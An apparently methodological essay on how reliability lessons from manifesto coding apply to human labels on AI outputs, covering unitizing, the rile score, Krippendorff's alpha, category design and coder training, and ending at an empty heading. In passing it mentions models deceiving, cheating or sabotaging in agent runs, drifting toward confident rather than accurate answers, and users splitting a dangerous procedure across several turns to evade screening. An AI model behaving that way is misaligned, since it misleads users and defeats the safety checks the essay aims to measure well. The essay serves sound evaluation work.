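# What the reliability record of manifesto coding implies for human labels on AI outputs

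## How party manifestos are coded and what labels on AI outputs are for

The Manifesto Project is a long-running political science research programme that measures where parties stand by labelling statements in their election manifestos. Trained readers, called coders, divide each manifesto into short statements and assign each one a category from a fixed list. The project calculates the party's position from the category counts, and other researchers use these positions to study elections, coalitions and governments.

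People now do a similar job on the outputs of AI models, marking what a chatbot has written as harmful or harmless, honest or deceptive, or better or worse than another answer. AI papers usually call these people annotators or raters, but they are coders too, because they read a text and apply a written rule, and somebody adds up the results and treats the total as a measurement. Political scientists have spent decades finding out how much such totals depend on who does the coding. The question is how much of what they learned holds for AI outputs.

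### The project and its names

David Robertson published a first version of the list of categories in 1976, for a study of party competition in Britain. In 1979 scholars who wanted to compare parties across countries formed the Manifesto Research Group (MRG) and began to revise the list for use beyond Britain. According to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002), the project's handbook for coders, the group's members at first collected their own data and relied on long discussions to keep the coding consistent. From 1989 the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, paid to expand the collection, and hired coders took over, using the handbook.

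The project has changed its name twice, and the literature uses all three names for essentially the same data. *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski 2016) dates the Manifesto Research Group (MRG) to 1979–1989, the Comparative Manifestos Project (CMP) to 1989–2009, and Manifesto Research on Political Representation (MARPOR) to the years since.

*Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)* (Volkens, Krause and colleagues, 2019) covers 738 elections and 4,456 manifestos. *Manifesto Project Dataset* (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that goes back to 1945 and includes more than 50 countries on five continents. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* that the total had passed 5,000 manifestos and three million labelled sentences by 2025.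 They also found 785 peer-reviewed publications by outside researchers listed on the project's website, so an error in the coding can affect many other studies.

### From manifesto to score

The first step is to choose the document. A party normally qualifies if it holds at least one seat in parliament, or two in a young democracy or a highly fragmented party system. The preferred document is the programme the party issued before the national election, partly because party conventions usually ratify these programmes, which commits the whole party rather than just a faction. If a party publishes no programme, the coder works from a substitute, such as a leader's speech or a newspaper's summary of the party's pledges.

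The coder is usually a political scientist and a native speaker of the language. After training and a reliability test, the coder cuts the text into quasi-sentences. A quasi-sentence is a sentence, or part of one, that makes a single statement. The sentence "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two. Headings, tables and introductory remarks by party leaders do not count. Coders do not always cut in the same places, and their disagreements can change every later result because the number of quasi-sentences is the denominator.

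Next, the coder gives each unit one of 56 categories, which the project groups into seven policy domains such as External Relations and Economy. Many categories come in opposed pairs, such as Military: positive and Military: negative. A unit that fits no category gets the code 000, although coders are told to avoid this if they possibly can. Volkens works through a seven-unit passage on international policy. Two units, a general promise of new initiatives and a promise of more aid to developing countries, go under Internationalism: positive. A promise to promote peace goes under Peace, and three promises about chemical weapons, Cruise missiles and nuclear bases go under Military: negative. The last, a promise to protect refugees, goes under Freedom and Human Rights.

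The project then turns the counts into percentages of the whole manifesto. Most users want a single number, and the one they most often take is the right-left score, or rile. As Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, write it, the score is

rile = (R − L) / N

where R is the number of units in right-wing categories, L the number in left-wing categories, and N the number of all units, including those in neither group and those the coder could not place. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The scale then runs from −100 to 100, though real manifestos rarely fall outside −50 to 50.

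Which categories count as right or left is a matter of definition. The project's program code, in the file *scaling rile*, lists 13 right-wing and 13 left-wing categories, and the other 30 count as neither. The right-wing list includes Free Enterprise, Law and Order, and Welfare State Limitation, but also Social Harmony, and Freedom and Human Rights. The left-wing list includes Market Regulation, Nationalisation, Welfare State Expansion, Peace, and Democracy. Volkens's passage on international policy thus has six left-wing units and one right-wing unit (the promise to protect refugees), so it scores 100 × (1 − 6) / 7, or about −71.

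A whole manifesto mixes its subjects more. Suppose a small party publishes one with 20 units, and a coder sorts them like this:

| Category | Units | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare State Expansion | 4 | left |
| Education Expansion | 2 | left |
| Market Regulation | 1 | left |
| Law and Order | 3 | right |
| Incentives (for business) | 2 | right |
| Environmental Protection | 4 | neither |
| Technology and Infrastructure | 3 | neither |
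| Uncodable | 1 | neither |

Here R is 5, L is 7 and N is 20, so rile is (5 − 7) / 20 = −0.10, or −10, which is slightly left of zero. Suppose that one of the three Law and Order units is a promise of counselling for victims of crime, and that a second coder reads it as a promise of welfare. R falls to 4, L rises to 8, and the score becomes −20. Changing one judgement out of twenty has doubled the party's distance from zero. How much an error changes the score depends on which categories the coder confuses. If the two coders had instead disagreed over whether a new railway was Technology and Infrastructure or Environmental Protection, the score would not have changed.

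The score also changes for reasons unrelated to error. If the party adds five sentences on the environment, N rises to 25 and rile goes from −10 to −8, although the party has taken nothing back. Lowe and colleagues give a starker case. A manifesto of 200 units, with 100 on the right and none on the left, scores 50, and adding 50 neutral units lowers the score to 40. They propose a logarithm of the ratio of right to left units, which neutral units cannot affect. The project's current software, *manifestoR*, also offers that measure, according to its manual (Lewandowski, Merz and Regel 2026), but rile remains the default.

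### One coder, one reading

The second coder in the example above is a luxury that the real project has seldom had. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, point out that nearly all manifestos have been through the process once, with a single coder. One reading gives one set of counts and no way of telling how different another coder's counts would have been. (The same three political scientists ran a recoding experiment to find out.)

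The coding of older manifestos is difficult to check even after the fact. Before 2009, coders wrote category numbers in the margins of a printed copy, added up how often each appeared and sent the totals to the supervisor. The dataset held those totals, so users mostly could not see which sentence had received which code. The project has routinely linked each code to its piece of text only since it moved to digital coding.

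The coder reliability figure listed in the dataset measures how a coder did on a practice text, not on the manifesto to which the figure is attached. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis (Benoit, 2011), explains that each coder works through a training document, and the project correlates the coder's category percentages with those of a master coding by Andrea Volkens. A high correlation does not mean that the coder labelled the individual sentences as Volkens did, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the percentages.

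Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, observed that the individual scores had never had an estimate of uncertainty, and proposed a way to simulate one. The version in the project's software draws a new set of labels at random, in the proportions the coder found, and recomputes the score. It repeats this 1,000 times by default, and the spread of the results is the margin of error. For the invented party above, the standard deviation would be about 17 points. For a manifesto of 2,000 units with the same proportions, it would be under 2 points.

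That is better than nothing, but it leaves out the error that matters most here, which is a coder's consistent habit of reading some sentences differently from other coders. Every simulated set of labels comes from the proportions that one coder found. If this coder always reads help for crime victims as law and order while most others would read it as welfare, all 1,000 simulated sets will reproduce that habit. A longer manifesto reduces the random part of the error but doesn't correct the habit.

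### What people label AI outputs for

Labels on AI outputs have three main uses, and a wrong label does something different in each.

One use of the labels is to train models. In a preference comparison, a coder picks the better of two responses to the same request. The developer may fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the model being trained until its responses score well. Developers also train safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful requests and responses, on examples that coders have marked as harmful or harmless. All these labels, including the mistaken ones, affect how a product behaves, and nobody publishes them as findings.

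A second use of labels is to calculate a rate for publication. A developer or an outside tester has coders label a sample of a model's outputs and reports the share with some property, such as 12 deceptive answers out of 400, or 3%. Of the uses of labels on AI outputs, this is the most similar to manifesto percentages, which are also counts of labels divided by a total. Claiming that a new model deceives less often than the old one means comparing two such shares, much as claiming that a party has moved to the left means comparing its manifesto percentages from two elections.

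The third use of human labels is to check model judges, which are language models that label the outputs of other models. Testers increasingly use these judges because people cannot read everything that AI models write. To check a judge, testers have people label a sample of the same outputs and measure how often the judge agrees. This method treats the human labels as correct, so when a human label is wrong, the judge's score falls if it labels the output correctly and rises if it makes the same mistake.

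Political scientists face the same problem with manifestos. In the 2025 study by Benoit and colleagues, language models summarised manifestos and scored the parties on six issues. The researchers used surveys of country experts as their benchmark, and also compared the scores with positions derived from the project's hand coding. They then tested both sets of estimates against coalition agreements. Standard theories predict that a coalition's agreed position will lie between those of its member parties, and the models' estimates fitted that prediction better than the hand-coded ones did. The study shows that researchers can test a language model without assuming that the human labels are correct, though it does not prove the hand coding wrong, since the theory could be at fault.

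### Reliability, validity and reference labels

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling of the same text gives the same result. Volkens discusses the manifesto sentence "We want more social security for workers," which a coder could put under Labour Groups or Welfare State Expansion. Under a rule in her handbook, a specific policy takes precedence over a social group. If every coder applies that rule and chooses Welfare State Expansion, the labelling is reliable. Similarly, a chatbot might state the maximum safe dose of a painkiller to somebody who has not explained why they want to know. If half the coders label the answer useful medical information and the other half label it harmful, reliability is poor, regardless of which half is right.

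Validity is the degree to which a label captures the property it is meant to. Reliability does not guarantee it. Benoit's slides give the example of labelling every unit in every manifesto as favourable to economic growth, which is perfectly reliable but not valid. Less absurd cases are harder to spot. Coders may all agree that a promise to protect refugees belongs under Freedom and Human Rights, and the formula will then count it towards the right. Agreement among coders cannot settle whether such a promise is evidence of a right-wing party, which is a question about validity. Similarly, coders may all mark a chatbot's fluent and confident answer as honest because it sounds confident.

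Reference labels, commonly called a "gold standard", are labels that researchers treat as correct in a test. In the Manifesto Project, Volkens's master coding of the training document provides them. For AI outputs, a tester might ask a panel of doctors to label 200 medical answers and then grade other coders, or a model judge, against the panel's labels. In both cases, people produced the reference labels by reading and judging texts, so the labels may be wrong.

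### How the two jobs differ

A manifesto is a public document whose text does not change after the election, so anyone with enough time and money can code a British party's 1983 programme again and compare the results. The set of manifestos is also limited, so the project can aim to code every document that meets its criteria instead of drawing a sample.

AI outputs do not form a fixed set, because a model will produce as many as people request. A tester must choose which requests to send and which responses to label, and a rate of 3% holds only for that selection. The outputs also change whenever the developer releases a new model. Coders who rarely missed a falsehood in one model's clumsy answers may miss many more in its successor's polished ones, so a measurement of their reliability can go out of date.

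Labels on AI outputs can also change what coders read next. A developer who trains a model on labels pushes it towards the kinds of answers coders approved. If the coders tended to prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the next model will probably sound more confident, and the next group of coders will have to judge its answers. By contrast, parties write manifestos for voters and journalists rather than coders, and mislabelling a manifesto adds an error to the dataset without changing the manifesto itself.

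## Dividing a text into units

Before coders can count statements, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. A computer can split a text at every space with perfect consistency, but the pieces mean little by themselves. A trained reader who splits the text where the meaning changes produces units worth labelling, though another trained reader may split it in other places. Benoit treats this as a trade-off between reliability and validity, and describes the expert's version as "Perfectly (?) valid".

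### The rule, and a short passage from New Zealand

In the 2002 handbook, Volkens tells the coder to start from the ordinary sentence and ask whether repeating a noun or a verb would turn it into two. "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces" can be split this way, so it counts as two units. Items in a list count separately even when they concern the same policy field, but a single idea can run for several lines and still be one unit. A sentence that states no policy can also count as a unit. If a party promises to defend farmers, announces "several measures" and then promises them higher payments, the coder records all three statements as units under Agriculture.

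Merz and colleagues give a later and stricter version of the rule. A quasi-sentence never extends beyond the end of a sentence, and the coder divides a sentence if it contains unrelated statements or if its parts could take different codes. The last condition makes the division depend on the list of categories. A coder who forgets a category may leave a sentence undivided, and then both a unit and its label will be missing.

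Benoit's slides include an exercise on a five-sentence passage from a manifesto of New Zealand's National Party. The official answer divides the passage into seven units. The table paraphrases the units and adds each category's place in the right-left score.

| Sentence | Unit | Official category | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continued high inflation will wreck the economy | Economic Orthodoxy | right |
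| 2 | Fighting the rising cost of living matters most | Economic Orthodoxy | right |
| 3 | People without jobs are wasted productive effort | Productivity | neither |
| 3 | The party supports full employment | Economic Goals | neither |
| 3 | The party supports the dignity of labour | Labour Groups: positive | left |
| 4 | Unemployment is no way to balance the economy | Labour Groups: positive | left |
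| 5 | A development council will return, and government will again consult academics, industry and labour | Corporatism | neither |

The official coder split the third sentence into three units, cutting at a colon and at an "and". The fifth sentence also has an "and", between restoring the council and resuming consultation, but the coder left it whole. A student who found eight units could defend that answer from the handbook.

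With two left-wing and two right-wing units, the passage scores zero on rile. Suppose a coder reads "full employment and the dignity of labour" as one promise and files it under Economic Goals. One left-wing unit disappears, and the score becomes 100 × (2 − 1) / 6, or about 17, because the coder didn't split the phrase in two. The label is hard to call a mistake, since the unit does contain an economic goal.

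### How much the counts vary

Many Manifesto Project trainees have divided the same test document into units, and Benoit reports that their totals had a standard deviation of 19 units. The chart of the results runs from 120 to 220 units, so a typical deviation was between roughly 9% and 16% of the total.

The test is imperfect evidence about working coders. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) explains that it was part of the training for new coders. Those who did especially badly received corrections and tried again, and only their second attempts count in the results. First attempts presumably varied more, while experienced coders may vary less. It was still the largest test available in which many people had divided one manifesto. The better-known recoding experiment by Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit did not measure how coders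 divide a text, because it gave them text that somebody had already divided. The labelling error it found is therefore in addition to the error from dividing the text.

When one coder divides a text into more units than another, the effect on the score depends on which categories the extra units fall into. Suppose one coder finds 160 units in a manifesto, of which 50 are right-wing, 20 left-wing and 90 neither. A second coder agrees about the meaning of every passage but divides the text more finely and finds 179 units, 19 more than the first.

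| Where the second coder cuts more finely | Right | Left | All units | Rile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the first coder's result) | 50 | 20 | 160 | 18.8 |
| Only in neutral passages | 50 | 20 | 179 | 16.8 |
| Only in right-wing passages | 69 | 20 | 179 | 27.4 |
| Only in left-wing passages | 50 | 39 | 179 | 6.1 |

The score ranges over 21 points even though every label in the table is right, but these are extreme cases. The score hardly changes if the second coder divides the whole text more finely in the same proportion. It changes more when coders divide some subjects more finely than others, which is more likely when a party lists its welfare promises in one long sentence and spreads its remarks on crime over several short ones.

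### Letting punctuation do the cutting

The obvious remedy is to label ordinary sentences, which Däubler and colleagues call natural sentences, instead of quasi-sentences. To measure what would be lost, they took 15 manifestos that the project's coders had marked up by hand, containing 8,481 quasi-sentences, and recorded the natural sentence to which each quasi-sentence belonged. A natural sentence ended at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and a bullet point also counted as one.

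Next they gave every natural sentence a single code from the quasi-sentences inside it. They did this in three ways, using the first code, the last code or one chosen at random. In the New Zealand passage, only the third sentence has more than one code. Using its first code, Productivity, gives the passage two right-wing units and one left-wing unit out of five, and a rile of 20. Using its last code, Labour Groups, brings the score back to zero.

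Differences that large in a five-sentence passage mostly cancel over a whole manifesto. *Day 6*, a later set of lecture slides (Benoit 2012), reproduces the main results. The category percentages from natural sentences correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from quasi-sentences, whichever rule the researchers used. In a regression on the logarithms of the percentages, the natural-sentence coding explained 98% of the variance in the original coding, and the slope did not differ significantly from one. The rile scores of the 15 manifestos also agreed closely. Däubler and colleagues concluded that quasi-sentences made the coding less reliable without adding useful information, and that natural sentences involved "no measurable loss in content validity".

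This is strong evidence for anyone who wants totals. But the authors say in a note that they assume differences between individual units are not of interest, and for some purposes they are. One of their Australian examples is a sentence affirming the need for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The coder treated it as one unit under Environmental Protection, though it could have been split into two, with the other under Productivity. Leaving out that one label barely affects the party's percentages, but it would matter to a researcher searching for every statement on productivity, or to an engineer using the labelled sentences to train a classifier.

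The design also favoured agreement. Nobody reread the natural sentences for this comparison, so a sentence containing one quasi-sentence kept its code. Such sentences are probably the majority. Däubler and colleagues mention an excerpt from a British Liberal Democrat manifesto for the 1999 European election with 83 natural sentences and 112 quasi-sentences. At most 29 of those sentences can have held more than one unit, so the two methods would automatically agree on at least 54. "Validity" here also means agreement with the older coding, so if the original coders shared a misreading, it would appear in both sets of percentages.

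Punctuation needs some interpretation too. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011), the researchers' own manual, treats a semicolon as the end of a sentence but not a colon. Under its rules, the people recording the data separate list items that have neither bullets nor semicolons if the separation is obvious. Some of the hand-coded originals it describes had no marks between units, and in others a quasi-sentence covered several sentences, against the rules. Someone has to settle a few odd cases before a mechanical rule gives everyone the same cuts, but that is much less work than asking a coder to judge every sentence.

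The Manifesto Project kept the quasi-sentence anyway. It has stored each unit with its code since it moved to digital coding, and more than 600,000 units were available in this form by 2016, according to Merz and colleagues. Because a quasi-sentence may not cross the end of a sentence, a researcher who prefers natural sentences can merge the units and apply any of the three rules, but one who starts with one label per sentence has to reread the text to recover the quasi-sentences. This is a good practical reason to use small units, even if they add nothing to the totals.

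### Machines that cut and label together

Earlier programs for labelling manifestos mostly relied on unit boundaries already drawn by human coders, so the programs were of little use on new text. Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, built systems that find boundaries and assign categories at the same time. Their main system combined a multilingual language model with a component that takes neighbouring labels into account. They repeatedly trained it on manifestos from most of 41 countries, each time testing it on a country left out of the training data.

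A unit counted as correct only if both its boundaries and its category matched the human coding exactly. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the system's units that were correct with the share of the human coders' units that the system found. The system scored 40.7 out of 100 on raw text and 48.6 when the researchers supplied the human boundaries. Having to find the boundaries therefore lowered the score by about eight points, but most of the mismatch remained without that task.

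The system's Rile scores for whole manifestos correlated almost equally well with the scores from human coding whether it found its own unit boundaries (0.74) or received them (0.75). This agrees with what Däubler and colleagues found using a different method. Errors in dividing the text affect individual labels much more than a score that averages over hundreds of them.

Nikolaev and Papay also tried two other language models on four countries, and the Bulgarian results are a warning against judging a system by one number. Llama 3.1, in a small version that had only 30 worked examples to go on, was the worst of the systems at matching units and labels in Bulgarian manifestos. Yet its rile scores had the highest correlation with the human ones, at 0.62. Flan-T5, which the researchers had trained specially for the task, matched far more units and had the lowest correlation, at 0.45. Some mistakes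 cancel in the total and others push it in one direction. (These were modest models even in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones could do.)

### What counts as one unit in an AI output

A tester labelling AI outputs has more units to choose from than a manifesto coder, and different users have settled on different ones.

| Unit | What it is | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim | One statement that can be true or false by itself | Tests of factual accuracy |
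| Sentence | Text up to a full stop or similar mark | Checking a summary against its source |
| Response | The model's whole answer to one request | Preference comparisons and ratings of harm |
| Turn | One message, read with the messages before it | Safety classifiers that screen chats |
| Conversation | All the messages from both sides | Studies of flattery or manipulation |
| Agent run | The full record of a model carrying out a task, with its commands and their results | Tests for cheating or sabotage |

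Four of these units have boundaries that can be found without reading the text. Software records where a response or a turn ends, and usually where a conversation or an agent run ends. A punctuation rule can separate most sentences, though the headings, tables and computer code in chatbot output need their own rules. Only the atomic claim fully shares the quasi-sentence's problem, because someone has to judge what counts as a single statement.

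An AI answer might state that Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Curie was born in Warsaw, and the rest is true. One tester counts two claims, the birth and the prizes, and reports that half are false. Another agrees on the facts but counts four claims, separating the place from the year and the physics prize from the chemistry prize, and reports that a quarter are false. The number of claims is the denominator of an error rate, just as the number of quasi-sentences is the denominator of rile, so dividing the true parts more finely makes a model look more accurate.

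Splitting a text can also change what a statement means. Suppose a chatbot writes that some parents believe a vaccine causes autism, but that large studies have found no link. A splitter that produces the fragment "a vaccine causes autism" creates a false claim that the chatbot never made. Removing a condition can also change the meaning. Advice to avoid a medicine "if you are allergic to it" becomes bad advice without those six words. Manifesto coders face a milder version of this problem, and Volkens tells them to read the whole paragraph before they code its first unit.

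Testers now often use a language model to split answers into claims, because dividing thousands of answers by hand is laborious. With fixed settings, the results may be fairly repeatable, but a different model or a reworded instruction can produce a different number of claims. Two published error rates are therefore comparable only if the same model, settings and instruction produced the claims for both.

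Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that units which do not fit the thing under study introduce uncertainty that the analyst cannot see. One of his examples is a radio talk show cut into 30-second pieces, which may separate questions from their answers. Labelling a chatbot's turns one at a time carries a similar risk, because a user can ask for one part of a dangerous procedure in each message and every reply may look harmless alone. Large units lose detail. A coder who marks a 40-message conversation "deceptive" has not recorded whether the model deceived the user once or throughout.

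### Measuring agreement on boundaries

If two people split the same answer into claims, comparing their totals is a weak test. Both may find 12 claims and put the boundaries in different places. Krippendorff makes this objection to a measure from 1950 that compared only the number of units each observer had found. His alternative is a version of his alpha coefficient for unitizing, and it has the usual form:

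alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the coders disagree systematically.

The observed disagreement is the average difference between the units marked by one coder and the units that overlap them in the other coder's version. The difference between two overlapping units is the length of text that belongs to only one of them, plus the length of the overlap if the coders gave them different categories. For a unit with no counterpart, the difference is twice its length.

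Suppose two coders mark false claims in a chatbot's answer. The first marks words 1 to 10, and the second marks words 5 to 12. Words 1 to 4 and words 11 and 12 belong to only one of the two units, so the difference is 6. If the coders had put the two units in different categories, the six shared words would also count, and the difference would be 12.

The expected disagreement is the disagreement the coders would produce if they placed units of the same lengths and categories at random. For two units of the same category with lengths a and b, the average over all the ways they can overlap is (a² + b²) / (a + b). With lengths of 10 and 8 words, that is 164 / 18, or 9.1. Alpha is then 1 − 6 / 9.1, or about 0.34, which is poor even though the coders agreed on half of the marked words. A real test would need many more than two units.

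In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark nine units between them in five categories. They match exactly in two places, overlap partly in two more, and in one place only one of them marks anything. The observed disagreement is 7.8 and the expected disagreement is 15.24, which makes alpha 0.488. When he ignores the categories and compares only which stretches the observers marked, alpha is 0.515. Since the two values are close, most of the disagreement is about where the units are rather than which categories they belong to. He adds that no standard would accept agreement this low.

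When two people disagree about an error rate, comparing alpha with and without the categories helps a tester see whether they disagree about what the claims are or about which claims are false. Better definitions of falsehood will not help if they disagree about what the claims are.

Krippendorff also offers coefficients that compare coders by the amount of text they put in each category, but these mostly disregard the boundaries inside a continuous stretch of one category. If one coder makes a paragraph on welfare a single unit and another cuts it into four, the coefficients can show perfect agreement, even though the second coder has added three units to the denominator. The first version of alpha is therefore the better choice when results are reported as a percentage of units. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*,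 propose a single procedure that matches up the coders' units and measures their agreement on both position and category.

### When the unit decides which model is worse

Even when coders agree perfectly on boundaries, researchers still have to choose which unit to report. Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions, and the coders make no mistakes. Model A gives short answers with 5 claims each, and model B gives long ones with 20.

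| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Claims | 500 | 2,000 |
| False claims | 20 | 40 |
| Answers with a false claim | 20 | 30 |
| False claims as a share of claims | 4% | 2% |
| Answers with a false claim as a share of answers | 20% | 30% |

A's claims are twice as likely to be false as B's, but B's answers are 1.5 times as likely to contain a false claim. Most of this reversal comes from length, because B's answers contain four times as many claims. If false claims fell at random at these rates, about 18% of A's answers and 33% of B's would contain at least one.

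The relevant comparison depends on how the answers are used. Someone extracting facts to fill a database will prefer B, because its individual statements are more often true. A patient who reads one answer and acts on all of it is less likely to act on a falsehood with A, though A's answer will also contain less information.

The share of false claims is the easier of the two measures to manipulate. If B's developer trains it to add ten trivial truths to every answer, the false share falls from 2% to 1.3%, but the number of misled readers stays the same. Neutral sentences dilute a manifesto's right-left score in the same way. A different splitter could also lower the false share without anyone intending it. If it cut A's true statements finely enough to find 1,000 claims where the first splitter found 500, A's rate would fall to 2%, the same as B's. Neither change affects the share of answers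 with a falsehood.

The tester should therefore choose a unit that fits the property being measured. Falsehood belongs to a claim, dangerous instructions may take up a whole response or several turns, and sabotage may be visible only over a full agent run. When a mechanical boundary fits the property, the tester should use it, because it removes one source of disagreement. When none fits, as with claims, a second person should independently split a sample of the text, and the tester should publish the agreement along with the rate. The tester should also record which answer each claim came from, so that anyone can calculate both percentages. If the two percentages rank the models differently, as they do for A and B, the tester should report both.

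## Writing the categories and preparing the coders

Once the text is divided into units, coders sort them into categories. In the 2002 handbook, Volkens describes 56 categories as few enough to memorise, but also tells coders who are stuck to reread the definitions. Coders have trouble with the rare categories because they forget them, and with the common ones because several may fit the same statement.

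### Close neighbours on a long list

One of the handbook's practice texts comes from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance. The official answer divides a single sentence about what is wrong with unemployment into seven units in six categories.

| The complaint about unemployment | Official category | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| It is a scandal | Economic Goals | neither |
| It takes away people's careers | Labour Groups: positive | left |
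| It harms the prospects of the young | Non-Economic Demographic Groups | neither |
| It wastes the country's resources | Productivity | neither |
| It prevents industrial recovery | Economic Goals | neither |
| It divides the nation | Social Harmony | right |
| It feeds hopelessness and crime | Law and Order | right |

The sentence scores 100 × (2 − 1) / 7, or about 14, so an attack on unemployment is scored slightly to the right. A coder could naturally read the whole list as one complaint about the economy, put all seven units under Economic Goals, and get zero. Volkens rules this out by giving more specific categories precedence over Economic Goals. Another rule gives specific policies precedence over claims about which party is fit to govern. Agriculture is an exception and covers every statement devoted to farming, even if a more specific policy would fit.

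Each of these rules defines the boundary between categories. A list of 56 categories has 1,540 possible pairs. Coders will never confuse most of these pairs, such as Peace and Agriculture, but adding a category that resembles several existing ones creates several new boundaries to define.

Coders nevertheless like to add categories. When the project expanded to the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe, they created more than 80 subcategories for local issues such as property restitution and relations with Russia. The project merged 30 of these back into the main list because they were almost empty, and kept 53. Volkens says that even trained coders create too many, and forbids them to add any without asking the supervisor, because unapproved additions could destroy the comparability of the data.

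### Keeping the list, merging it or replacing it

Comparability is also the main reason for leaving the list alone. *Content analysing multi-level authority and cultural identity claims* (Volkens, Alonso and Gómez, 2009) describes the data as the only basis for tracking parties' preferences over so many decades and countries. A new list would end that series unless somebody coded the old manifestos again. The old results could not simply be converted, because the dataset holds only totals for most manifestos coded before 2009.

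They also report that the categories cover 98% of the average manifesto. This shows that coders can find a category for nearly everything, but not that two coders would choose the same one. A vague category such as Economic Goals raises coverage, as does the instruction to avoid the uncodable category if at all possible.

The Policy Agendas Project, a separate programme that tracks which issues governments attend to, made a similar choice. Maxwell School's *Training Module 1* (2025) teaches coders to put reliability ahead of absolute validity, so that the data stay usable over time. The argument is reasonable for trends, because a misreading that affects every year equally mostly cancels out when a researcher compares two years. It fails if the texts change in a way that makes the misreading more common.

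A researcher who distrusts the distinction between two categories can combine them without changing the category list. Productivity and Economic Goals both count as neither left nor right, so combining them leaves rile unchanged and removes any error from confusing the two. Combining Social Justice with Welfare State Expansion is harder because only Welfare State Expansion counts as left. Some parties' scores will change whether or not the combined category counts as left.

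Merging categories afterwards is usually safer, because the researcher can undo it as long as the original labels survive. Each of the project's subcategories has a four-digit code that begins with its parent's three digits, so a program can merge them back into the parent automatically. But if an old category combines two subjects that now need to be separated, somebody has to redesign it and read the texts again, as with units that are too large.

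Lists of harms in AI outputs present the same choice. Suppose two coders label 100 chatbot responses and disagree about 14. In eight cases both see harm, but one calls it harassment and the other hate speech. In the other six, only one coder sees harm. Merging harassment with hate speech raises agreement from 86% to 94%, but it leaves the six disagreements that affect the published rate of harmful responses.

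Developers also revise their policies between model versions, which makes scores from before and after the change incomparable, just as a new list of manifesto categories would. For example, a developer's old model might give harmful answers 6% of the time under the old policy, and its new model 4% of the time under a new policy that no longer counts mild profanity. If relabeling the old model's answers under the new policy gives a rate of 3%, the new model is worse by that definition, even though the reported rate fell.

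Relabelling a few hundred stored outputs takes far less work than recoding sixty years of manifestos, so AI developers have a weaker excuse for keeping a bad list of categories. They should change the list when they need to, record which version produced each label, and label a sample of old outputs under both the old and new versions.

### Learning the rule or learning the teacher

Manifesto coders may not begin until the supervisor has checked their practice test. Volkens warns that those who start early might have to do everything again. While coding, they keep a written record of every decision the handbook does not cover and send difficult sentences to the supervisor, translated into English if necessary. The 2009 handbook has three rounds of exercises, some of them "blindfold", with the solutions in an appendix. Merz and colleagues describe later training in which coders receive extensive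 feedback, and consider it essential if coders are to understand the categories consistently and reach acceptable reliability. They cite a 2013 study by Lacewell and Werner on reliability but do not give a figure.

When coders correct a mistake in this training, they learn the written rule if the handbook settles the case, and otherwise they learn what Volkens would do. The two are easy to confuse because both improve the test score, which measures agreement with Volkens's own coding. Somebody who has the handbook but has never met Volkens can learn only the written rule.

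Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023), in *Coding quality in manual content analysis*, repeat Krippendorff's warning that training sessions can create unwritten rules that coders and researchers share. Their experiment gives an idea of how much training might contribute. Four communication students coded 300 German tweets about abortion after an hour of training. Another 150 people, recruited through an online job platform, each coded 30 of the tweets without training. Everyone had the same short codebook, and two of the researchers had coded the tweets first to provide reference labels.

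| What the coder recorded | Students matching the researchers | Crowd matching the researchers | Students agreeing with each other | Crowd agreeing with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's position on abortion | 83% | 74% | 73% | 67% |
| Factual or emotional tone | 18% | 22% | 52% | 49% |
| Mention of the current law | 91% | 86% | 91% | 84% |
| Number of question marks | 94% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
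| Number of exclamation marks | 91% | 89% | 90% | 88% |

The students did better on position and on mentions of the law, but training may not be the whole reason. They were also much younger than the crowd and were studying communication. Both groups received feedback based on the researchers' labels every five tweets, so the "untrained" crowd had some training too. Results differed much more between categories than between groups. Coders made errors about a tenth of the time even when counting exclamation marks, which requires no interpretation.

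The results for tone are the most worrying. The students agreed with each other about half the time, but with the researchers on fewer than one tweet in five. Extra training would probably have brought the students closer to the researchers, but it would not have shown whether the researchers' idea of an emotional tweet was sensible, or whether a stranger could have learned it from the codebook.

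A developer can check whether its training has added rules to the written policy by asking a few competent people who have never spoken to the team to label outputs using only the policy. If they agree with the trained coders, the policy contains the rule. If they agree among themselves but differ from the trained coders, the training has added something that the developer should write down. The developer can also have two trainers teach separate groups from the same document. If coders agree well within each group but poorly across groups, the trainers are supplying part of the rule.

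Writing everything down also has drawbacks. Niemann-Lenz and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which more detailed category descriptions improved agreement and a 1953 study in which they did not. Very detailed rules can also lead coders to focus on whatever is easy to spot. If a policy defined a manipulative answer as one with three or more flattering adjectives, coders would agree closely but miss most manipulation.

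### What coders know about the author

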